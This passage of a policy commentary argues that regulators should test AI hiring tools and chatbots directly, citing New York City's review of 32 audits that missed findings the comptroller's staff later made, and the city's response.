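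Someone outside the company still has to compare the documents with the product. New York City's officials had 32 audits to review and missed nearly everything the comptroller's staff later found. According to DLA Piper, the city responded by agreeing to train its staff, write down its review procedures and, where appropriate, add interviews and demonstrations of the hiring tools. A chatbot demonstration requires a phone, a test account and a few messages, so a state has little excuse for reviewing only the paperwork.
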